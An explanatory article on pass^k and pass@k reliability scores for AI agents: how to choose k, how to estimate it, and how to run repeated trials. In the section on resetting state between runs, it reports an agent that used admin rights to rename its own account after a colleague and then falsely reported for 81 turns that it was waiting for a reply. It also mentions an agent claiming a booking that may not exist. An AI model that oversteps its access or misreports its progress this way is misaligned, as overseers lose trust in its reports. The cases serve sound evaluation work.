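# All-of-k reliability scores for AI agents (pass^k): choosing k and estimating the score

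## What pass^k and pass@k measure

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next step. The model samples its words from a probability distribution, so the same agent can handle a request correctly once and fail at the identical request later. An average success rate does not show how often this happens. An agent that passes 80% of a test suite may always handle four of the five kinds of request and always fail at the fifth, or it may handle every kind 80% of the time. A company needs to know which is true before it lets customers use the agent.

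An all-of-k score, usually written pass^k and spoken "pass hat k", is the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. The older score pass@k ("pass at k") is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Benchmarks report the average of each score over many tasks.

A task is one test item with a fixed starting state, a goal and a pass/fail check. A run is one complete attempt by the agent at a task, and the check scores it as a pass or a fail. Some papers call a run a trial, rollout, sample or episode. A good check scores what happened rather than what the agent claims. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent says it has booked the flight, but the result depends on whether a reservation exists in the database.

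The letter p stands for the agent's true probability of passing a given task in one run. Evaluators can only estimate it from repeated runs. Each task has its own p, perhaps 90% for one and 50% for another. The value also depends on the agent, since another agent may succeed more or less often on the same task (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*).

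A pass can also mean that the agent avoided a particular harm. For example, an agent may have to free up disk space on a server, with a check that fails the run if the production database is gone afterwards. Here p is the probability that the agent does not destroy the database during one clean-up.

### The scores for a single task

Suppose that the k runs are independent, so that the result of one run has no bearing on the odds of the next. The probability that all of them pass is then p multiplied by itself k times:

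pass^k = p^k

For pass@k it is easier to start from failure. A single run fails with probability 1 − p, all k runs fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and in every other case at least one run passes:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass^k is usually defined over independent trials. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) defines it as the probability that k independent episodes all succeed, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) explicitly assumes independent, identically distributed trials for both pass^k and pass@k.

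At k = 1 the two formulas both give p. As k grows they move apart, at a speed that depends heavily on p:

| k | pass@k, p = 0.5 | pass^k, p = 0.5 | pass@k, p = 0.9 | pass^k, p = 0.9 | pass@k, p = 0.99 | pass^k, p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 90% | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 99.9% | 72.9% | >99.9% | 97.0% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 0.4% | >99.9% | 43.0% | >99.9% | 92.3% |
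| 25 | >99.9% | <0.1% | >99.9% | 7.2% | >99.9% | 77.8% |
| 100 | >99.9% | <0.1% | >99.9% | <0.1% | >99.9% | 36.6% |

How fast pass^k falls as k grows depends on p, the agent's pass rate on a single run. Anthropic writes that by k = 10 pass@k approaches 100% while pass^k falls to 0%. This is roughly right for its example agent, which has p = 0.75 and a pass^k of about 42% at k = 3 and 6% at k = 10. It is wrong for an agent with p = 0.99, which still has a pass^10 of 90%. When p is close to 1, pass^k falls to one half after about 0.7/(1 − p) runs, which is 7 runs at p = 0.9 and about 70 at p = 0.99. An agent that fails a tenth as often can therefore do about ten times as many runs before a failure becomes more likely than not.

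The pass@k columns are nearly useless for telling good agents apart, since all their values are at least 99.6% by k = 8. For the server clean-up, pass@k would make no sense as a measure because it would give the probability that at least one of k clean-ups left the database intact. With p = 0.99, the agent has a 63% chance of destroying the database at least once in 100 clean-ups.

For a benchmark with T tasks, whose probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_T, each score is the plain average of the one-task values:

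pass^k = (p₁^k + p₂^k + … + p_T^k) / T

pass@k = 1 − ((1 − p₁)^k + (1 − p₂)^k + … + (1 − p_T)^k) / T

The order of operations matters a great deal. The power comes first, task by task, and the average second. (These are the true values; estimating them from a limited number of runs takes different formulas.)

### Pass@k comes from code generation, where tests can pick the good attempt

The idea behind pass@k goes back at least to Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019). Their paper, *SPoC*, describes a system that translated pseudocode into C++ programs. The system could compile and test up to B candidate programs against public test cases, and the paper reported the "success rate at B", the share of problems for which the system found an acceptable program within B attempts. The single most probable translation was right about a quarter of the time, and the best method reached 44.7% with 100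 attempts. The attempts were not independent draws, because the system searched through candidates in a chosen order, but the principle of generating many candidates, testing them and keeping one that works is the same.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) adopted the score from Kulal and colleagues, called it pass@k, and used it to evaluate Codex, an OpenAI model that writes Python. Their test set, HumanEval, contains 164 hand-written programming problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. A unit test is a small program that checks whether the code gives the right output for a given input. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, it produced at least one correct solution for 70.2% of them.

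Chen and colleagues report one-sample success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 for three of the problems. The formula gives a pass@100 of practically 100% for the first two, although a single attempt by Codex would usually solve the first and fail the second. Even the third, which Codex solves once in 200 tries, has a pass@100 of 39%.

Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of the best of k samples, chosen by an oracle that knows the unit tests. They also measured performance without the oracle. Codex-S, a further-trained version of Codex, solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample and 77.5% when they used the unit tests to choose among 100. When they instead chose the sample with the highest average log-probability, a rough measure of the model's confidence, it solved 44.5%. The extra 99 samples therefore raised the solve rate by about 40 percentage points with selection by unit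 tests, but only about 7 with selection by log-probability.

In the same experiments, the best temperature depended on k. Temperature controls how random a model's sampling is. For a 679-million-parameter model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because more varied samples raise the chance that at least one is correct. Tuning an agent for pass@100 may therefore make a single attempt worse.

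Marc Brooker, in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (January 2026), objects to the score's spread from code generation to agents in general. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, calls pass@k "exponentially forgiving" and illustrates the point with dice. Let a twenty-sided die "pass" when it shows one particular face. It passes 5% of the time, yet its pass@25 is 72% and its pass@100 is 99.4%. For any agent that succeeds at all there is some k that makes it look excellent. People who use agents are far less generous, Brooker argues: if ten attempts produce one success, they conclude that the product is junk. They also give agents jobs with several steps and are satisfied only when every step works, and for that he considers pass^k a much better measure. (Strictly, a job with several steps multiplies several different probabilities, whereas pass^k multiplies one probability by itself, but the effect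 is equally harsh.)

The objection is to how people use pass@k, and Brooker still accepts the score where tasks are simple, evaluators are reliable and no human is in the loop, because the cost of extra attempts grows linearly while the failure rate shrinks exponentially. The gap between 77.5% and 44.5% in the Codex experiment shows how much this depends on the evaluator. Pass@k fairly describes what the user receives when a cheap and trustworthy check runs on each attempt before it takes effect. A function that fails its tests never leaves the developer's machine, but an agent that has refunded the wrong customer cannot undo the refund by getting the next attempt right.

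Pass@k can also help find broken tasks. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails a task in all 100 runs, the most likely explanation is that the task is broken, with an ambiguous instruction or a faulty check.

### Pass^k comes from customer service, where the customer gets one attempt

Yao, Shinn and colleagues at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, proposed pass^k in *τ-bench* (2024), along with a benchmark for such agents. According to the peer-reviewed version (2025), pass@k suits tasks with good verification, such as code generation, while pass^k suits customer service, where the agent has to be reliable and consistent.

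The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each, the agent talks to a customer played by a second language model, which follows a script the agent can't see. The agent uses tools to read and change a database, and it must follow a written policy, for instance that it may exchange an order only after delivery. In one retail task the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. Yao and colleagues wrote and revised each script until only one outcome was correct under the policy. To find ambiguous scripts, they ran every retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 Turbo agent and inspected the tasks with zero or low success rates.

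Once the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct end state. The agent passes if the two are identical and its messages contained the information the customer needed, which for Mei Davis means the two amounts. The conversation may otherwise take any course, which makes the check fast and objective but means it misses some errors. For example, an agent that processes a return without first asking the customer to confirm breaks the shop's policy and can still pass.

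Each repeat of a τ-bench task uses the same script and starting database. Only the sampled wording of the customer and the agent varies, so the k runs are like the same person bringing the same problem and phrasing it a little differently each time. An agent built on GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models available, passed about 61% of the retail tasks at k = 1 and about 25% at k = 8, though these scores no longer reflect what agents can do. Sierra's own summary, *τ-Bench*, describes the 25% as the chance of resolving eight cases of the same issue with different customers, but the eight runs measured repeated attempts with the same customer.

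### The average of powers is not the power of the average

The benchmark score at k = 8 was about 25%, some thirteen times the roughly 2% predicted from the 61% alone by computing 0.61^8.

The prediction fails because it applies a 61% chance of success to every task. The true score raises each task's own p to the eighth power and then averages the results, so a few tasks with p near 1 keep the score up while the rest contribute almost nothing. For k = 2, the average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance of p across tasks, and a variance is never negative. The same inequality holds for larger k because the curve p^k bends upwards. Pass^k therefore exceeds the k-th power of the average p unless every task has the same p. It cannot exceed the average, since p^k is at most p. With an average of 61%, pass^8 could have been anything from 2% to 61%, and the observed 25%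 means that the agent was dependable on some tasks and poor on others.

When tasks differ in their success rate p, computing from the average p underestimates pass^k and overestimates pass@k. Milletarì and Kundu describe a population in which three quarters of the tasks have p = 0.2 and one quarter have p = 0.8, for an average of 0.35. Computing from that average gives a pass^8 of 0.02% and a pass@8 of 97%. Computing each task's score separately and then averaging gives 4.2% and 87%.

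Raising a benchmark's average success rate to the power k, as one would for a single task, gives the correct pass^k only if every task has the same success rate. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), an online explainer, uses this shortcut to compute a pass^3 of 34.3% for a flight-rebooking agent that succeeds on 70% of individual requests. If the agent always succeeds on seven kinds of request in ten and always fails on the other three, its pass^3 is 70%. Measured results are often far from the shortcut's predictions. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), a coding agent passed 34.4% of tasks at k = 1 and 15.5% at k = 5, where the shortcut predicts 0.5%.

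Two agents can have the same scores at k = 1 and k = 8 but differ in how reliably they handle individual tasks. For example, two hypothetical agents both match GPT-4o's scores of 61% at k = 1 and 25% at k = 8, after rounding. Agent A always succeeds on a quarter of the tasks and has p = 0.48 on the rest. Agent B has p = 0.88 on 69% of the tasks and never succeeds on the other 31%. A shop could give agent A a quarter of its request types and expect no failures on them. It couldn't do this with agent B, which passes all eight runs only 36% of the time even on its best tasks. At k = 16, agent A still scores 25%, while agent B scores 9%. The difference would also be clear from the pass rates of the individual tasks.

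## Choosing k from how often the agent meets a situation

The right k depends on the deployment. A shopper who returns goods twice a year and a hosting company whose agent frees up disk space three times a day need different values of k, even if p is the same in both cases. To find k, an evaluator first decides whether one failure makes the whole series of encounters a failure, where an encounter is one occasion on which the deployed agent meets a given situation. The evaluator then chooses the situation, the period to count over (the horizon), and whose experience matters, and counts the encounters.

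### When one failure spoils the whole

All-of-k scores suit cases where the first failure causes most of the harm. If an agent deletes the only copy of a customer database, later successes won't restore it. The scores also suit a company that has promised its clients zero incidents, since the first incident already breaks the promise.

Many failures simply add up. An agent that quotes a wrong delivery date costs the shop one annoyed customer each time, and the hundredth mistake costs about as much as the first. For these the better figure is the expected number of failures:

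expected failures = k(1 − p)

As a rule of thumb, pass^k is the better measure when the first failure would be far worse than the second, and a count of failures is better when the second would be about as bad as the first.

Whether an action can be undone helps decide if pass^k is the right score, but doesn't settle it. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which proposes a severity scale for attacks on tool-using agents, lists 24 tools of a workspace assistant. Fourteen of them only read data. It marks four of the others as reversible (creating a file, creating a calendar event, rescheduling one and adding participants to one) and six as irreversible (deleting a file, deleting an email, appending to a file, cancelling an event, sending an email and sharing a file). Nobody can unsend an email, but most wrong emails need only an apology, so a company would count them. Sharing the wrong file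 with an outsider can end a contract, so pass^k is the right score for that action.

Whether anyone can undo an action also depends on the deployment. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, rated 536 tools on a five-level scale of reversibility. Their ratings disagreed with the tools' built-in annotations for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. An AI-assisted reviewer then approved 148 ratings, only 75 of which matched theirs. In experiments with files, databases and browsers, recovery depended on whether someone had saved the earlier state and on what had changed since. A published label may therefore be wrong for a company's systems, so the company should check its own backups before it calls a deletion final.

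The probability of at least one failure, 1 − p^k, never exceeds the expected number of failures, k(1 − p), and the two are close while the expected number stays below about 0.1. When the expected number is 0.1, the probability of at least one failure is 9.5%, but when it is 1, the probability is only 63%. The expected number also stays correct when encounters influence one another, whereas p^k assumes they are independent.

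### Counting encounters

Suppose that each time an agent clears space on a server, it has a 0.001 probability of causing the loss of the production database, so p = 0.999. The horizon is one year.

| Whose experience counts | Encounters in a year | Chance of no harm | Expected harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user who meets the situation twice | 2 | 99.8% | 0.002 |
| A company that meets it three times a day | 1,095 | 33% | 1.1 |
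| 1,000 such companies together | 1,095,000 | practically zero | 1,095 |

All three rows describe the same agent. It is almost perfectly safe for the user, but it has a 67% chance of losing the company's database within the year. The company's managers need that probability rather than the expected count of 1.1, which is slightly misleading because a company can't lose a database twice unless it has restored it in between.

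For the 1,000 companies together, the all-of-k score has more than 400 zeros after the decimal point. It would still be practically zero if the agent were ten times safer, so it can't guide any decision. A vendor or an insurer should instead plan around the expected number of losses, which is roughly 1,095. If the encounters are independent, the actual number will almost always be between about 1,030 and 1,160. The vendor can use the expected count for a single company to estimate how the losses are spread over the year: about 330 companies will have none, about 370 will have one, and about 300 will have two or more.

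The encounters that count toward k are usually those of the party that bears the loss. If the agent deletes a database, that party is the company that owns it, and if the agent ruins a holiday, it is one traveller. For a scandal that would end the product, it is the vendor, so k covers every encounter in the deployment. A vendor worried about such a scandal can't justify a smaller k to get a comfortable pass^k. It has to make p extremely close to 1 or put a safeguard outside the agent.

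The same calculation can start from a target score and give the p that the agent needs. If the hosting company wants a 99% chance of a harmless year, p^1,095 must be at least 0.99, so the agent may cause harm in at most one in about 109,000 clean-ups. For a 99% chance that all 1,000 companies have a harmless year, the limit is one in about 109 million.

The natural horizon is often a contract term, a budget year or the life of a guarantee. If the agent changes within that horizon, the calculation should use each agent's p for the situations it handles. For example, if the company switches after six months to a better agent that causes harm with probability 0.0001, the chance of a harmless year is 0.999^548 × 0.9999^547, or about 55%.

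### When the number of encounters varies

Customers don't all meet a situation equally often. Let K be the number of encounters for a customer chosen at random. The probability that this customer sees no failure is the average of p^K over the distribution of K:

score = P(K = 0) + P(K = 1)·p + P(K = 2)·p² + P(K = 3)·p³ + …

Putting the average number of encounters into p^k underestimates the score when that number varies between customers. Suppose p = 0.9, half the customers never meet the situation, and the other half meet it four times. The average is two encounters, and 0.9² is 81%, but the true score is the average of 100% and 65.6%, which is 82.8%. This happens because, as k grows, p^k falls steeply at first and then flattens, so customers with few encounters raise the average by more than customers with many encounters lower it.

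A common model for K is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that arrive independently at a steady average rate. If the mean is λ, then K equals j with probability e^(−λ)·λ^j / j!. Multiplying each of these probabilities by p^j and adding them up gives

e^(−λ) × (1 + λp + (λp)²/2! + (λp)³/3! + …) = e^(−λ) × e^(λp) = exp(−λ(1 − p))

The exponent is minus the expected number of failures. For the hosting company with λ = 1,095, the score is exp(−1.095), or 33.5%, compared with 33.4% for exactly 1,095 encounters. The Poisson correction makes little difference when p is close to 1, but it matters for an unreliable agent with few encounters. At p = 0.5 and λ = 2, the score is 37%, compared with 25% for exactly two encounters.

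Differences between customers matter much more. In every row of the next table, companies average 1,095 encounters a year and the agent has p = 0.999, so the average expected number of harms is 1.095 per company per year.

| How encounters vary between companies | Companies with no harm in the year |
|---|---|
| Every company has exactly 1,095 | 33.4% |
| Poisson, same rate for every company | 33.5% |
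| Poisson, with rates spread exponentially around the mean | 47.7% |
| Nine in ten have 100, one in ten has 10,050 | 81.4% |

The third row uses 1/(1 + λ(1 − p)), the average of the Poisson result over an exponential distribution of rates. In the last row, the average k doesn't represent any company well. Nine companies in ten have about a 90% chance of a year without losses, and the tenth can expect about ten losses. An evaluator who finds such a split should choose a separate k for the heavy users and report their score separately.

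The Poisson formula also counts customers who never meet the situation as successes. Suppose an agent fails half the time in a rare situation that customers meet 0.1 times a year on average. The formula gives exp(−0.05), so 95% of customers see no failure in a year. Among customers who meet the situation at least once, only 49% see no failure. The 95% figure is reasonable for estimating a company's complaint volume but very misleading for judging the agent.

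### The same situation k times, or k different situations

GPT-4o's pass^8 on τ-bench's retail tasks was about 25%. Raising its average pass rate to the eighth power gives 2%, which is wrong as a pass^8 but correct as the chance of passing eight independently drawn tasks with one attempt at each.

- What is the chance that the agent handles one situation, picked at random, correctly eight times in a row? This is the average of p^8 over the situations, about 25%.
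- What is the chance that it handles eight situations, each picked at random, correctly one after another? This is the average p raised to the eighth power, about 2%.

The 25% applies to a customer who keeps making the same request, or to a business unit that deals with one kind of case all day. The relevant figure is 2% for a sales clerk who passes the agent whatever comes in, because eight random requests will almost certainly include one that the agent handles badly.

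Writers mix the two up easily. An example in *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents with simulated users, starts from an agent that passed 8 of 10 runs of a task and arrives at a pass^8 of 2.2%, which it describes as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience. This holds only if all eight users bring the same request. Eight users with eight different requests call for the average p over the requests, which ten runs of one task can't supply. (The 2.2% is also a noisy estimate. An agent whose true p is 0.8 has a pass^8 of 16.8%.)

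The difference grows with k. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of its runs and had a pass^20 of 47.5%. Its chance of handling all of 20 different requests drawn at random from the same tasks is 0.665^20, or 0.03%. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, passed 57.4% of its runs and had a pass^20 of 17.6%. Its chance with 20 random requests is about 0.001%. For repeated requests, Claude Opus 5 is clearly the better choice, with almost three times Kimi-K3's score. For a day of mixed requests, both models would almost never get through 20 without a failure, so the figures to compare are their expected failures, 6.7 for Claude Opus 5 and 8.5 for Kimi-K3.

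Both calculations also assume that the company's requests have the same mix as the benchmark, which is seldom true. Claude Opus 5 passed 81% of its runs on Li and colleagues' retail tasks and 50% on their hotel and travel booking tasks. At those rates, the chance of handling all eight of eight random requests correctly is 18% for retail and 0.4% for travel. An evaluator who knows the company's mix should weight each task by its share of the requests before averaging.

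Most companies fall between the extremes, with several situations that each return at their own rate. If the encounters with situation i are Poisson with mean λᵢ, the probability of no failure at all is

exp(−(λ₁(1 − p₁) + λ₂(1 − p₂) + …))

so the evaluator only has to add up the expected failures. Suppose the hosting company's agent also moves a database to a new version once a week, with a harm probability of 0.005, and changes access rights once a month, with a harm probability of 0.002. The expected harms in a year are 1.095 from clean-ups, 0.26 from the database moves and 0.024 from access rights, 1.379 in all. The chance of a harmless year is exp(−1.379), or 25%. Clean-ups cause nearly four fifths of the expected harm although they have the lowest harm probability per encounter, so the company should work on them first.

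*SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) divides pass^k by pass@1 and calls the ratio robustness. If the runs of each task are independent, this ratio is the probability that an agent that has handled a situation correctly once will also do so the next k − 1 times. For GPT-4o on τ-bench it was about 25/61, or 41%, so most customers who relied on the agent for seven more returns after a first success would have met a failure. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the chance that the next 19 encounters also succeed is 71% for Claude Opus 5 and 31% for Kimi-K3. A company that tries each kind of request once and deploys the agent wherever it passed should use this ratio rather than pass^k, because it has selected situations where the agent already succeeded instead of picking them at random.

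### What counts as the same situation

To count how often an agent meets the same situation, an evaluator has to decide how much two encounters can differ and still count as the same. The narrowest definition requires the same words, which fits a scheduled job that sends the agent an identical instruction every night. A wider definition requires the same intent, such as exchanging an office chair for the cheapest version, whoever asks and however they phrase it. The widest requires only the same type of request, such as any exchange.

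When existing benchmarks repeat a task, they hold more fixed than the customer's intent but less than the customer's exact words. In τ-bench the customer's script stays fixed. Yao and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for the agent and 1.0 for the simulated customer, so most of the variation between runs came from the customer's wording. Their stated aim is broader, as they want agents to be consistent "across different kinds of users with the same request". Li and colleagues use a slightly narrower test that also fixes the customer's opening message, so the simulated user's wording varies only in its replies when the agent asks for further details.

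A wide definition is risky because it can group cases with very different p. Nguyen and colleagues took English customer-service tasks and changed only the language, to Vietnamese, Indonesian, Thai, Filipino or Mandarin. The average pass rate was 62% in English and 61% when only the conversation was in the other language. It fell to 51% when the tools, policy and database were in that language too, and to 45% for Thai. So a shop with an English back office can treat a Thai customer's return as the same situation as an English customer's, but a Thai shop with Thai records can't use the English result. Some drops were larger than the average; Qwen3-235B, for example, went from 59% to 25% on the retail tasks.

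Sometimes two tasks have the same wording and intent but require different actions because their data differ. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models industrial data analyses in which a check decides whether the agent may continue. For instance, an agent must not analyse the variation in a product if the gauge that measured it is too imprecise. The benchmark paired tasks at the same point of the same workflow, with data that passed the check in one and failed it in the other. The models chose the right route 92% of the time when they should continue and 19% of the time when they should stop or change course. An evaluator who groups both cases under "analyse the process data" gets about 73% with the benchmark's mix of cases. The success rate would be much higher in a factory with good gauges and much lower in one with bad gauges.

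A workable rule is to fix in the task whatever stays the same for the party whose experience counts, and to vary everything else between runs. The hosting company has one server layout, so the layout belongs to the task, and the evaluator needs several tasks with different layouts to represent different companies. The hosting company's engineers phrase the request differently each time, so the phrasing should vary between runs.

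The choice can change the score a lot. Suppose half of all phrasings are safe and the other half cause harm with probability 0.002, so the average is still 0.001. If engineers vary their phrasing at random, the chance of a harmless year is 33%, as before. If each company's script always uses one phrasing, half the companies are certain to have a harmless year and the other half have an 11% chance of one, so the average chance across companies is 56%.

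Defining a situation narrowly splits the encounters into many situations with a small k each, and each situation needs its own tasks and runs. Each score will look good because its k is small, but the company faces all the situations together. Adding up the expected failures across the situations corrects for this, as in the example with the three server jobs.

### Published benchmarks take k from the number of runs

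Published values of k have little to do with how often an agent meets a situation. The following table covers the benchmarks discussed above and CORE-Bench (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), in which agents try to reproduce the results of published papers from the papers' code and data.

| Benchmark | k | Runs per task (n) | Reason given | A score at that k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (Yao and colleagues) | 8 | at least 3 for the main results | none for k = 8 | about 25% (GPT-4o, retail) |
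| CORE-Bench (Siegel and colleagues) | 3 | 3 | three runs to calculate confidence intervals | 8.9% (GPT-4o, hardest level) |
| SEATauBench (Nguyen and colleagues) | 3 | 3 | none for three | roughly 41% (average of three models, English) |
| DMAIC-Bench (Peng and colleagues) | 3 | 3 | repeats to measure consistency, none for three | 10% to 29% (13 models) |
| Thinkingbox (Li and colleagues) | 20 | 20 | less sampling noise and an estimate of reliability | 47.5% (Claude Opus 5) |

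In four of the five benchmarks, k equals n, the number of times the researchers ran each task, so the score they report is the chance that all n runs pass. None of the five bases k on how often an agent meets a situation. Yao and colleagues write that deployed agents must stay reliable "across millions of interactions", but they chart the score only up to k = 8 and don't explain why they stop there.

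Cost is a plausible reason for small values of k, though the published explanations are mostly about statistical noise. Only Siegel and colleagues mention money directly. They ran a second agent, AutoGPT, once instead of three times because of the cost, and they stopped any agent that spent more than $4 on a task. This limited n, and k then followed n. In the τ-bench paper, one GPT-4o run of a retail task cost $0.38 for the agent and $0.23 for the simulated customer, which comes to about $70 for the 115 tasks, though Yao and colleagues put it at around $200. Running every task 1,095 times to match the hosting company's year would have cost at least $77,000.

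Habit probably also plays a part. Nguyen and colleagues compared multilingual agent benchmarks and found that every benchmark with repeated runs used three per task.

In pass^k, k is the number of future encounters, which doesn't depend on how many runs the evaluator makes. The usual estimator calculates the share of all possible groups of k runs, chosen from the n runs made, that contain only passes, so it works only for k up to n. This limit can make k seem like a property of the test. Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran each of 500 coding tasks ten times, describe pass@k as the share of tasks solved if one selects k of the ten attempts at random. Milletarì and Kundu likewise use groups of observed runs to estimate pass@k, but they define the quantity of interest as the outcome of k future attempts.

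Setting k equal to n also makes results hard to compare across evaluations. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) highlights the share of tasks that an agent passes in all of its n runs as a direct measure of reliability. An agent with p = 0.9 on every task would score 73% with three runs and 35% with ten, so an evaluator who does more runs reports a lower score for the same agent. Publishing the number of passes for each task avoids the problem, because readers can then compute the score for any k up to n.

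If an agent meets a situation three times a day, the published values of k cover less than a week: k = 3 covers one day, k = 8 less than three days and k = 20 less than seven. If its probability of causing harm is 0.001 per encounter, pass^3 is 99.7%, pass^8 is 99.2% and pass^20 is 98.0%, but its chance of a full year without harm is only 33%. For a shopper who returns goods twice a year, k = 8 is generous because it covers four years.

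### Where the counts come from

The best source for choosing k is usually the company's own records from before it deployed the agent. For example, the industrial benchmark *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes about 4,200 maintenance work orders from 11 years, with time stamps and standard failure codes. The benchmark uses these records to test agents on questions about maintenance history, but they would also give k directly. Counting the orders per year for each failure code gives the number of encounters with each kind of fault, and the variation from year to year gives the distribution of K. The orders total about 380 a year, so an agent that mishandled one in 1,000 would have a 68% chance of getting through a year without a mistake.

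Outsiders rarely have access to such data. Patel and colleagues searched a catalogue of 135 public industrial datasets and found only one with any work orders or operational context. A k chosen from old records can also be too low, since people may ask for a job more often once an agent does it in minutes.

AI companies publish coarser usage data. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with agents, both in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and through its public API, which other firms use to build products. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls are to do with software engineering* (2026), customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each make up only a few percent of the tool calls on the public API. These shares show where agents are used, but they can't determine k because they don't measure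 how often any one user meets a given situation.

Tool calls are also the wrong unit for most tasks. A test of the server clean-up covers one whole clean-up, which may take dozens of calls, so the evaluator has to count clean-ups. Sessions are too large a unit, since a long one may contain several clean-ups. TechRadar reports that Claude Code now works on its own for over 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier, though Anthropic's finding concerns the longest sessions. As sessions grow longer, an evaluator who counts them will underestimate k.

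For a single user, hours of use give a starting point for choosing k. Anthropic also studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and puts average use at 20 hours a week, or about 1,000 hours a year. If a developer asks the agent to delete old files once every ten hours, which is a guess, then k is about 100 for a one-year horizon. The study's session counts can't be used to count encounters, because they work out to 1.7 sessions per person in seven months. That is too few for people who use the tool 20 hours a week, so the sessions must be a small sample.

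With a harm probability of 0.001, the developer's chance of a harmless year is 90% at k = 100, 95% if the true k is half as large, and 82% if it is twice as large. For the hosting company, the same errors in k move the score from 33% to 58% or 11%. A rough guess is therefore good enough when the expected number of failures is well below one, or so far above one that the score is practically zero anyway. When about one failure is expected, the company should count how often the agent meets the situation.

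## Running and scoring the repeated trials

The test runs should resemble the real encounters they represent. Each run should start from the state the deployed agent would find, and the runs should differ from one another in the same ways that real encounters do.

### What to reset between runs

An agent changes its surroundings, so the evaluator has to undo the changes before the next run. If the first clean-up of a server deletes 40 gigabytes of old logs, the second has nothing left to do and may pass without testing anything. In a shop, the first run refunds an order and the second run can't refund it again, so it fails even if the agent does everything right. Four kinds of state need resetting:

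- the database and any other records that the agent can change
- files, including temporary files and the history of commands
- the agent's memory, such as earlier conversations, notes and saved plans
- cached tool state, such as stored search results, login sessions and counters that limit how many requests a user may make

Agents also make unexpected changes to their environment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent used its administrator rights in the company chat to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Clearing the agent's memory wouldn't restore the account name, so the next run would start with the wrong name still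 in place. A clean-up script undoes only the changes its writer thought of, so it is safer to start every run from a fresh copy of the whole environment.

Memory left over from earlier runs can change p. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* reports an experiment on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, in which a language model compared an agent's earlier successes and failures on a task and wrote a plan for its next runs. After two rounds, pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1% for GPT-5 and from 38.2% to 42.4% for Kimi K2.5, but fell from 67.3% to 66.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model had the pass/fail results when it wrote the plans, so stray notes would probably have a smaller effect. If the deployed agent keeps notes between encounters, the evaluator should load the same realistic set of notes before every run.

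### What should vary between runs

Setting the temperature to 0, as evaluators often do to make runs repeatable, doesn't remove the variation between runs and can change how well the agent performs.

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the software that passes a model's commands to the computer and returns the results) and ran each combination ten times at the model's recommended temperature and ten times at 0. The highest and lowest of the ten benchmark scores for the same combination and temperature were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. At temperature 0, the standard deviation was between 1.0 and 1.8 points, and it was never smaller than at the recommended temperature.

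Some of this variation comes from the servers that run the model. They process many requests at once, and small rounding differences can change which word the model picks. Once one word differs, everything after it can differ too. In one example at temperature 0, two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same coding task in Django, a web framework, began with 93 identical tokens (words or pieces of words). One run then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

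With the same scaffold, DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. The evaluator should therefore use the temperature the company will use.

A steady benchmark score can hide a lot of variation on single tasks. Devstral-2, the strongest of the three models, scored between 61.8% and 65.0% in ten runs of the benchmark with one scaffold. Its pass@5 was 76.2% and its pass^5 was 49.1%. The difference means that about 27% of tasks would have both a pass and a failure in five runs.

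The study of desktop agents combined temperature 0 with a server set-up in which other requests can't affect the output. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for the model OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a small Qwen model. All three still had a pass^3 at least 29% lower than their pass^1. The remaining variation probably came from the desktop, for instance when a window took longer to open.

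The user's wording can also change the result. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks and 165 GAIA questions, which require web searches and work with files. They ran each task five times with the same instruction, at temperature 0 where the model supported it. They also had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction five ways in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing words, and told the simulated airline customers to write in that style throughout.

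Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time when given identical instructions, and newer models were only slightly more consistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Models differed widely in their sensitivity to rewording, but most handled simulated tool failures and changes to the data format well.

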